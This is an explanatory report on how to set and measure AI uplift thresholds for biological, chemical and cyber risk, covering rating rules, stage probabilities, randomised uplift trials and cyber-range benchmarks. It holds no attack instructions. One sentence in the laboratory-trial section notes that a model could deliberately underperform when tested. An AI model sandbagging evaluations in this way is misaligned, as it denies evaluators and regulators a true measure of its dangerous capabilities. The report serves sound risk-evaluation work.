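The steps on the rating scales may also be unequal. Moving from 2 to 4 on an 11-point scale may turn nonsense into a poor plan, while moving from 7 to 9 may turn a plan that fails into one that works, yet both are converted to a gain of 20 points. Gupta and colleagues partly avoid this problem when they compare separate groups, because their statistical test depends only on the order of the scores. But they also require a gain of at least 10% of the scale's range, which treats every step as equal. Probabilities do not have this problem. If the estimates are right, a rise from 20% to 40% and a rise from 70% to 90% both mean 20 more successes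 in every 100 attempts.

### The 25-point and halfway rules

Raman and colleagues turn such ratings into a verdict on CBRN weapons. Under their rules, a model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant attack stage, it does any of the following:

- It raises the probability that an adversary who attempts the attack will succeed by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan, or another key technical or operational dimension, by at least 25 percentage points.
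- Where evaluators rate the model's effect in other terms, by comparison with human experts, it closes half the gap between the non-expert baseline and expert level, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 percentage points.

The invented model above meets the second condition because its accuracy rose by 25 points, even though completeness rose by only 15 and probability of success by 10. Under the rules, a small gain on one dimension does not offset a large gain on another. This is cautious, but it also means that a model can cross the threshold by improving the text of a plan without making the plan much more likely to work.

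The figure of 25 comes from Anthropic's earlier "yellow line" for CBRN, a 25-point increase in accuracy, which Raman and colleagues describe as roughly equivalent to their "substantial" level. They treat Anthropic's "red line", at which a non-expert reaches expert level, as "severe". Anthropic had called the red line a "substantial" lowering of barriers, so it and Raman and colleagues used "substantial" for very different amounts of help.

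Even the status of the yellow line caused confusion. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter guessed that the red line was the actual threshold and the yellow line a buffer below it. In a later discussion there, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter who appears to speak for Anthropic said "yellow line" was the company's name for a safety threshold translated into test scores.

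Raman and colleagues give no calculation to show why the figure should be 25 points rather than 20 or 30. They take a figure that Anthropic had used for accuracy and apply it to completeness and probability of success, although 25 points may mean something different on each measure. The number is a judgement about how much help is too much, and nobody has derived it from an acceptable number of attacks or deaths.

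Gupta and colleagues at Amazon call uplift "material" if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the scale's range, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, give a 10% increase on a single dimension as an example of an effect that evaluators could detect but that need not be significant. The 15-point gain in completeness in the example could therefore count towards material uplift at Amazon while staying well below Berkeley's threshold. Amazon's test is stricter in another respect, because the gain must appear both when participants write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve an existing plan.

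The halfway rule requires scores for experts and for novices without the model. If novices score 20 and experts 80, the threshold is halfway between them, at 50. If novices score 50 and experts 66, halfway is 58, a gain of 8 points, which falls short of the 10-point minimum. On the most natural reading, a model would then have to raise novices' scores to 60 to reach the threshold. In general, the required gain is half the gap between novices and experts or 10 points, whichever is larger.

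The minimum prevents a trivial gain from counting as intolerable just because novices were already close to experts. But when the gap is under 10 points, a model could bring every novice up to expert level without crossing the threshold, as when novices score 50 and experts 58. The reasonable explanation for such a small gap is that the test is too easy to separate novices from experts, in which case it is a poor measure of the danger.

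The 25-point rule and the halfway rule require the same gain when experts lead novices by exactly 50 points. With a wider gap, the halfway rule is more lenient. If novices score 20 and experts 80, a model that raises novices to 47 exceeds a 25-point limit but falls short of halfway. With a gap between 20 and 50 points, the halfway rule is stricter. Someone has to decide before the test whether a score counts as accuracy, completeness or a similar dimension, or as a measure in "other terms", because a developer who chose afterwards could pick the more convenient rule.

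### Why stages have to be multiplied

If raters judge each stage as though the earlier ones had succeeded, evaluators can multiply the stage probabilities to get the chance that the whole plan works. For four stages,

P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>.

The stage-by-stage rule can miss a large increase in the overall chance of success, which is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance at each of four stages without the model and an 84% chance with it. Each stage gains 24 points, just under the limit, so none triggers the rule. But overall success rises from 0.6<sup>4</sup>, about 13%, to 0.84<sup>4</sup>, about 50%.

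The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 75%, which meets the rule exactly, while another stage stays at 1% and the rest are certain to succeed. The model would cross the intolerable-risk threshold even though the overall chance of success rises only from 0.5% to 0.75%.

The second case may be more realistic for biological weapons today. A product of probabilities cannot be larger than its smallest factor, and Anterola and colleagues argue that the limiting stages are currently those that require physical work and tacit knowledge, which is skill acquired by practice. They conclude that large gains at the earlier, mostly information-based stages may change the real risk little unless there are also gains at the later stages. A regulator might still want to act on a large gain at one stage as a precaution against future risk,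 because the next model or a better-trained attacker could remove the remaining obstacle.

The Berkeley rules apply to "any relevant CBRN attack stage", but their first condition refers to the adversary's probability of success "in carrying out a CBRN attack", which could mean the whole attack. On that reading, the four-stage example exceeds the threshold, with a gain of about 37 points, and the example with a 1% bottleneck does not. Both results are more sensible than those from the stage-by-stage reading, so anyone who adopts the rules should say whether the probability is for one stage or the whole attack.

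Evaluators who multiply success rates across the stages of a plan should do so for each participant first and then average the results. If they average each stage first, they will underestimate overall success whenever people who do well at one stage also tend to do well at the next. For example, if half the participants have a 90% chance of success at each stage of a two-stage plan and the other half have a 10% chance, the average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the first half complete the plan 81% of the time and the second half 1% of the time, so the true average is 41%.

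"Given an attempt" also needs a definition. An attacker who has a 50% chance of passing a stage on each try, and gets three independent tries, will pass it 87.5% of the time. A rater who assumes one try and another who assumes three could therefore give very different probabilities for the same plan, even if they agree on everything in it.

More elaborate methods keep the stages but combine them explicitly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes listing the tactics an attack requires, asking experts how a given test result would change the chance of success at each, and combining their answers by repeated random sampling, so that the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about every step. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson and colleagues explore Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities in which the chance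 of one event can depend on others. Both methods require many more estimates than the Berkeley rules, so there are more chances to get one wrong.

### Percentage points against ratios

A model that raises a novice's chance of success at one stage from 1% to 20% makes success at that stage twenty times as likely, but it stays under the threshold because the gain is only 19 percentage points. If the chance of success at each of three other stages remains at 60%, overall success also becomes twenty times as likely, rising from about 0.2% to 4.3%. A rise from 50% to 75% at a single stage crosses the threshold, although it multiplies the chance of overall success by only 1.5.

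The stages' probabilities multiply, so when one stage improves by a certain ratio and the others stay the same, the whole plan improves by that ratio. When several stages improve, their ratios multiply. In the four-stage example, each stage improved by a factor of 1.4 (84 ÷ 60), and 1.4<sup>4</sup> is about 3.8, which matches the plan's increase from 13% to 50%. Gains in percentage points do not combine this way, so a limit in points is a poor fit for a chain of stages. Such a limit is least sensitive at the weakest stage, where a gain of the same number of points raises the plan's chance of success the most.

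Ratios have faults too. A rise from 0.001% to 0.02% is also twentyfold, but may be too small to matter. When the baseline is close to zero, a small change in how raters score a few weak plans can double or halve the ratio, and if the baseline is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. A novice who already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.67, so a rule against doubling would never apply.

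Readers also can't tell from a ratio alone whether a model has crossed a threshold set in points. Gupta and colleagues list earlier trials, including one in which Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 100, a ratio of 2.53 means a gain of 25 points or more only if the baseline is above about 16, and a ratio of 1.70 only if it is above about 36. Readers therefore need the baseline too, and they can calculate either measure if the evaluator publishes the scores with and without the model.

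A regulator could set limits on both relative and absolute increases, for instance by investigating any tenfold increase and any gain of 25 points. Whether a tenfold increase from a tiny baseline justifies a halt depends on how many people will try and how much harm each success would do. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a framework for converting capability test results into such risk assessments.

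### When raters disagree

Gupta and colleagues brought in an additional specialist when two ratings differed by three or more steps on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a probability. Two raters could therefore rate the same stage at 20% and 49% without a third opinion. This 29-point gap exceeds the 25-point gain that counts as intolerable under the Berkeley rules.

The comparison still has value despite disagreement of this size, because individual differences tend to average out over many plans, and a harsh rater who marks plans from both groups lowers both averages. But harshness can also shrink the gap between them. Suppose one panel gives novices' plans an average of 20 points without the model and 50 with it, a gain of 30. A second panel ranks the plans identically but gives each one half as many points, so its averages are 10 and 25, a gain of 15. If the threshold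 lies between those two gains, the same model fails under the first panel and passes under the second.

The halfway rule handles this better, as long as the same panel also rates the experts. If the first panel gives experts 80, the second gives them 40, and under both panels the model closes exactly half the gap between novices and experts. The gains of 30 and 15 points both exceed the 10-point minimum, so both panels reach the same verdict. This is an advantage over a fixed number of points, but evaluators must recruit experts to write plans as well as to mark them.

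Averaging may also hide systematic disagreement among raters. In the Amazon study's biological exercise, technical specialists gave plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon as intended, while operational specialists gave them 25%. For causing casualties on the intended scale, the figures were 2.6% and 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower figure in each case with a threshold based on how often past plots had succeeded. The threshold for casualties was 4%, so the model fell below it on the technical specialists' figure but would have been far above it on the operational specialists' figure.

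If the plan has to overcome both scientific and operational obstacles, and technical specialists see scientific ones that operational specialists miss, the true chance of success should be no higher than the lower estimate. But both groups rated the whole plan, and the technical specialists may have been too pessimistic about what novices can do. A cautious evaluator would report both estimates and, because the gap is so wide, find out what the two groups disagree about.

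The Delphi method is the usual way to reconcile experts' estimates. As *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes it, experts first give their estimates independently, with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the agreements, disagreements and unusual arguments, and the experts revise their estimates until they converge. Meta used a Delphi process in its Llama 3 study to reduce bias and variability among raters. Three rounds typically take three to four months, which makes the method hard to fit between the end of a model's training and its release, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Convergence shows only that the experts agree, which may be because they found an error in someone's reasoning or because the minority gave way.

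### A rough rule or an undefined adjective

Raman and colleagues say that evaluators with the same evidence should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even a rough figure comes closer to meeting that standard than an adjective does. Two evaluators who apply the 25-point rule to the table's ratings for stage 2 will both find that the model has crossed the line. If they had to decide whether its help was "meaningful", they might disagree, with one citing the 25-point gain in accuracy and the other the 10-point gain in probability of success.

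Amazon's framework set a threshold at "material uplift", and Stelling and colleagues criticised it for never specifying how much uplift was material. The later study by Gupta and colleagues supplied a figure, which outsiders can now criticise as too high or too low. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, plots a total score for each participant in an uplift study, then concludes from this and other evidence that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is "immaterial" compared with openly available models. It states no limit to check that conclusion against, so a reader who accepted every score could still dispute it.

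The defence is weaker when evaluators run separate exercises. They may divide the attack into different stages, recruit stricter raters or give different instructions about missing detail, and any of these choices can move a result by more than the few points that separate a pass from a failure. A regulator who wanted consistent verdicts from the 25-point rule would have to standardise the stages, scales and rater instructions as well as the threshold. If every panel also scored the same sample plans, outsiders could see how strict each panel was.

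## Measuring uplift in controlled trials

If the people who used the model were already better planners, the result cannot be trusted, even when raters score consistently. Evaluators guard against this with a randomised controlled trial, the design medical researchers use to test drugs. They recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the model, and compare how well the two groups do.

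### How a trial works

With random assignment, only luck can make one group more skilled or more motivated than the other, and luck matters less as the groups grow. If volunteers could choose their group, AI enthusiasts might all choose the one with the model, and some of them might have done better than the other volunteers even without it.

Markers should not know which group the work came from, because a marker who expects the model to help may read a vague answer more generously. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that guarded against this bias. Participants went by pseudonyms, two couriers with no part in the analysis collected their samples, and staff tested samples from both groups in mixed batches. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so their hopes or frustrations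 may still affect how hard they work.

Researchers should also name a primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the trial, before they see any data. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a model that provides no uplift has a one in 20 chance of showing an effect. If researchers test ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A developer who wanted a reassuring answer could instead emphasise whichever outcome showed no gain.

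Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome, the share of participants who completed three core tasks. They later switched to a significance test better suited to small numbers of successes and lowered the pass mark for one task. They made both changes before they learned who had used the models, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a result.

### What the model is compared with

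In a hypothetical trial, novices' plans score an average of 30 out of 100 with the internet, 40 with the internet and specialist textbooks, 52 with last year's model and 58 with this year's. The gain from this year's model is 28 points over the internet, 18 over the internet and textbooks, and 6 over last year's model. Only the gain over the internet exceeds the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues propose.

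Trials also need to define what counts as "the internet" for the control group. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of for that group, including the AI summaries in search engines. They let participants read forums but not post questions, and blocked email and messaging. A real novice could ask a stranger for advice, so this control group may have been at a disadvantage, which would make the models look more useful. However, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, which would have the opposite effect. Excluding them did not change any conclusions.

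Comparing a new model with existing ones measures its marginal risk, the risk that its release adds. This comparison is useful because another model may add little immediate danger if attackers can already use an equally capable one. But when every developer makes only this comparison, it leads to the slippery slope of small increases in risk that Raman and colleagues warn about.

Anthropic ran into this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One test, which involved no human participants, asked the models questions about unusual biology. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.41 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic took the small gain as weak evidence against a large jump in ability. But SecureBio, the organisation that wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 0.10, far below both models. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect",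 in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, and did not treat the result as strong evidence of safety.

A fixed baseline avoids this. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for example, uses a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues write that OpenAI's cyber tiers don't specify a baseline, and that OpenAI uses the idea of marginal risk to account for other developers' behaviour. A regulator could ask for a model's uplift over both a fixed baseline and existing models. It would use the first to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and the second to help judge how much difference withholding the model would make.

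### Trials of written plans

The first large trials, published in 2024, found little uplift. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research organisation, had small teams plan a fictional biological attack with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Meta's exercise with Llama 3 also found no significant uplift.

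A small trial can find "no significant uplift" even when the uplift is real. OpenAI's design separated biologists from students, which left roughly 25 people in each group. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, meaning that a typical participant scores about 20 points from the average. A gain would then have to reach about 11 points to count as significant. The biologists' gain of 0.88 out of 10, or about 9 points out of 100, would not be significant even if it were entirely real.

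Later models produced gains large enough for small trials to detect. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic contrasts this with a 2023 experiment of similar design that found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models.

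These trials were small, with 8 to 10 people per group according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers. With ten per group and the same standard deviation of 20, the margin of error on the gain is about 18 points in either direction. Such a trial can show that a model helps a great deal, but not whether the true gain is closer to 25 points or 50. Anthropic's reported 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4 is therefore best read as "large" rather than as a precise ratio. Even so, in July 2025 the institute listed no comparable trial for the other six developers, although OpenAI and Meta had run their own the year before.

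Anthropic has continued to run such trials, though on different tasks. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluations in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that average scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. That is a gain of 41 points on a 100-point scale, and a ratio of about 2.5. The similar ratio for Opus 4 does not mean that models had stopped improving, because the two trials used different tasks and control groups. In the virology trial, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

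Trials with novices provide little evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not do so. An independent assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. A controlled trial would be even harder to arrange, because it would need enough people with this rare expertise to fill two groups.

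### From the page to the laboratory

A good plan may still fail in the hands of someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Early attempts to test this were too small to be conclusive. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory procedures to carry out, with or without Claude, and saw no uplift. Even those without the model did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested a more complex procedure, with or without OpenAI's o1 model, but also had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

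Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in the Boston area. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

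Few participants in either group finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

To see how much of that could be luck, an analyst can calculate the standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically vary if the trial were repeated with new volunteers:

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

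An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4, from −8.8 to 6.1 points. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This approximation is unreliable with only nine successes, and Hong and colleagues used a better method, which gives −9.9 to 6.9 points. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the group without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about equally compatible with a model that cuts success by three quarters and one that multiplies it by two and a half.

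The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. With a true baseline of 6.6%, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17% but only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, so it would more likely than not have missed a real benefit of moderate size.

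There are signs of such a benefit in other results. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture (keeping living cells growing), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, but that comparison deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks. On average, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

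Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. (This is a separate estimate from the primary outcome, though the upper limits happen to match.) It is probably the best single summary of the trial's results on individual tasks. It is still weaker evidence than a preplanned analysis would provide, because the researchers chose it after learning that the primary outcome was inconclusive.

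The models helped participants start tasks more than finish them. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

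More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models or better tools could help more. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. No trial can correct for a model that deliberately underperforms when tested.

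In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better still when working alone, so novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

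This result and the laboratory trial's can both be correct, because Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers while Hong and colleagues measured finished laboratory work. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. A developer that tests only written answers could therefore greatly overestimate how much its model helps at a practical stage. If it tests only the full procedure, almost nobody may succeed, and it would learn little about how much the model helped people progress.

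### How certain the verdict should be

Raman and colleagues mention two ways of comparing a result with a threshold, which can lead to different conclusions about the same trial. Under an average rule, a model passes if the average measured gain is below the threshold. Under an upper-bound rule, it passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold.

Suppose a trial measures a gain of 15 points, scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the limit is 25. With n people in each group, the 95% interval is

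15 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ n).

With 25 people per group, the interval runs from about 4 to 26 points, and the model passes under the average rule but fails under the upper-bound rule. With 100 people per group, the interval narrows to about 9 to 21 points, and the same model passes under both rules because the estimate is more precise.

The choice of rule also affects how often a trial wrongly passes or fails a model. The table shows the chance that a model will pass, assuming the same standard deviation and limit and normally distributed errors.

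| True gain | People per group | Chance of passing, average rule | Chance of passing, upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 25 | 96% | 42% |
| 15 points | 100 | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 30 points | 25 | 19% | 0.2% |
| 30 points | 100 | 4% | Almost 0% |

Under the average rule, a model that exceeds the limit by 5 points has nearly a one in five chance of passing a small trial, and its developer would gain nothing by paying for a larger trial. The upper-bound rule almost eliminates that error, but in a small trial it has a more than even chance of stopping a model that is 10 points under the limit. The developer can fix this by recruiting more participants, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the party that can reduce it. For a catastrophic harm, this is a good reason to prefer the upper-bound rule.

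The study needed to clear a model quickly becomes larger and more expensive as the measured gain approaches the limit. In this example, a model with a measured gain 10 points below the limit needs a study of about 31 people per group to pass under the upper-bound rule. At 5 points below, the study needs about 123 per group, and at 1 point below, more than 3,000. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number of people. In practice, a developer whose model is within a few points of the limit will find it cheaper to add safeguards than to prove they are unnecessary.

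In the laboratory trial, whether the models pass depends on what the limit applies to. For the full core sequence, the upper end of the interval was 6.9 points, so the models pass both rules easily. For cell culture alone, Hong and colleagues measured a gain of 13.6 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1. If a regulator treated cell culture as a separate attack stage, the models would pass the average rule but fail the upper-bound rule.

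The trial's result on the full sequence can satisfy a 25-point rule under either reading without ruling out that AI doubles the number of novices who succeed. From a baseline of 6.6%, a model would have to raise the success rate to nearly 32%, almost five times as high, to add 25 points. Doubling the rate would add only 6.6 points, which lies within the trial's interval.

A trial would need roughly 230 people per group, three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a typical result to rule out a doubling. This assumes that the models have no effect and that 6.6% of people succeed in both groups. Evaluators could also learn more from a smaller trial by counting how many steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues suggest, because many more people get partway than finish. They would then need other evidence of how often partial progress leads to success.

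## Using test results as trigger lines

A company that releases several models a year can't run an eight-week laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' on each one. It needs a cheaper test that it can run on every model, and it must decide in advance which result will oblige it to act. Risk managers call this kind of measure a key risk indicator.

If a company doesn't specify in advance which test result counts as crossing a threshold, it can decide afterwards that a high score was not so worrying. Anterola and colleagues note that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named the tests that would show whether a model had crossed a chemical or biological threshold. Version 3.2, from April 2026, calls for "a compelling argument" that the likelihood of catastrophe has not risen significantly. An argument can draw on more evidence than a test score, but under this version no particular result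 obliges the company to act.

### What makes a good indicator

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI consider four sources of evidence: red-team exercises, uplift studies, reports of real incidents, and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive, but these are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. Reports of incidents involving AI are still too scarce. That leaves benchmarks, which evaluators can run cheaply on any model.

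Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks that are unsaturated (the best models still score well below the maximum), validated by the research community, and made up of tasks that specialists have confirmed beforehand are relevant to the risk. They judge validation by how often researchers cite a benchmark and whether influential leaderboards include it, which measures its reputation more than its accuracy. Anterola and colleagues are stricter and require that someone independent be able to repeat the test.

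Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, fails the first criterion. Several companies use it, but the best models already solve about 93% of the puzzles, so even a far more capable model could score only about seven points higher. It only partly meets the relevance criterion, because solving separate puzzles does not show that a model can carry out a long attack.

Anterola and colleagues prefer The Last Ones, a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The best average was 22 steps when Anterola and colleagues assessed the test, so it could still measure improvement. It is also directly relevant because a model has to link many steps together, as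 a real intruder would. It only partly meets the validation criterion because nobody outside AISI has replicated the results.

Whether a benchmark is suitable for setting a trigger line can depend on how evaluators run it. On the full version of CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best models succeed about 20% of the time. On a subset that OpenAI runs with its own software, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Anterola and colleagues accept the full version as a possible indicator but exclude OpenAI's, so a rule that named only "CyberGym" would let a developer choose which version to use.

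### The proposed cyber floor

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum cyber threshold for all companies. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. The model would get 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run, counting everything it reads and writes. Evaluators would fix the number of runs beforehand, along with the harness (the software that lets the model issue commands and see the results).

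The cut-off is zero because no model released before 2026 had finished the range, so the first completions marked a real change in ability. A cut-off of 5% would need a reason for choosing 5% over 3% or 10%. The zero cut-off also does not depend on any estimate of the dollar cost of cybercrime. It is the lowest in a proposed series of thresholds, and the higher ones cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended networks.

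The table combines results from Anterola and colleagues with those from two AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10, with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15, only 5 with the full budget |
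| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10, only 5 with the full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | No separate figure | 6 of 10 |

AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 runs for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) shows. OpenAI's system card gives the same count. AISI's May report raises it to 3 of 10 and gives no reason for the change. AISI may have run the model again, and ten new runs of an unchanged model could easily produce one more success.

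AISI's explanation for Mythos Preview is that Anthropic supplied a newer version of the model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. On these runs alone, the improvement could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never completed it. Together, the results make a real improvement likely, so a developer should repeat the test on each new version, even when the model's name stays the same.

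Anterola and colleagues pair the newer version's 6 completions with the average of 22 steps that AISI reported for the first version. This doesn't change the result, because both versions cross the floor, as does GPT-5.5 on either count. Under a common floor, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to act in April.

### Why the token budget has to be fixed

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack fails the test, though it might have finished with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues cite an AISI paper that found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. They present this as a gain in the rate of full completions, but it must refer to steps completed, because the AISI paper came out before any model had finished the range. With a 59% gain, a model that averaged 10 steps on the smaller budget would average about 16 on the larger one.

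A developer could easily avoid crossing a threshold that doesn't state a token budget. It could give the model 10 million tokens, record no completed attacks and report that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues call such a threshold "implicitly permissive", since the same model might finish the attack for anyone willing to use more tokens.

Fixing the budget at 100 million tokens makes results comparable, but it does not show the limit of what a model can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how fast each of five models was still improving on this range as it approached 100 million tokens. They counted a model as levelled off if it gained less than one percentage point (about a third of a step) per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five were still improving faster than that. The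 oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

The finding for Mythos Preview qualifies the claim by Anterola and colleagues that performance shows no plateau. AISI had also reported in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, but that result was for the first version. For the other three models, a failure at 100 million tokens may be due as much to the token budget as to the model.

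McFadyen and colleagues also found, across several subjects, that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate the capabilities of new models more than those of old ones. They recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets. A regulator could keep 100 million tokens as the trigger and require a few longer runs when a model fails but is still completing new steps at the end of its budget.

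### One success in ten runs

To keep one lucky run from deciding the verdict, Anterola and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count. This interval, often called exact, suits small numbers better than the approximation applied earlier to the laboratory trial. A model would cross the floor only if the lower end of its interval were above zero.

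This gives no protection against a single lucky run. The lower bound is the true success rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would be only just plausible. For one success in n runs, using a one-sided 95% bound, it is the value of p that solves

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

After one success in ten runs, the lower confidence bound on the model's success rate is about 0.5%. After one success in 1,000 runs, it is about 0.005%. The bound can never be zero after a success, because a model with a true rate of zero would never succeed. A rule that requires the bound to be above zero is therefore the same as a rule that counts any completion.

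The rule can also miss a capable model. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as about 26%, the value of p for which (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05. After five failures, the number of full-budget runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the limit is about 45%. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of every model with no completions as below 5%, or as roughly zero for GPT-4o, but it would take 59 failures in a row to establish a rate below 5%, not ten or fifteen.

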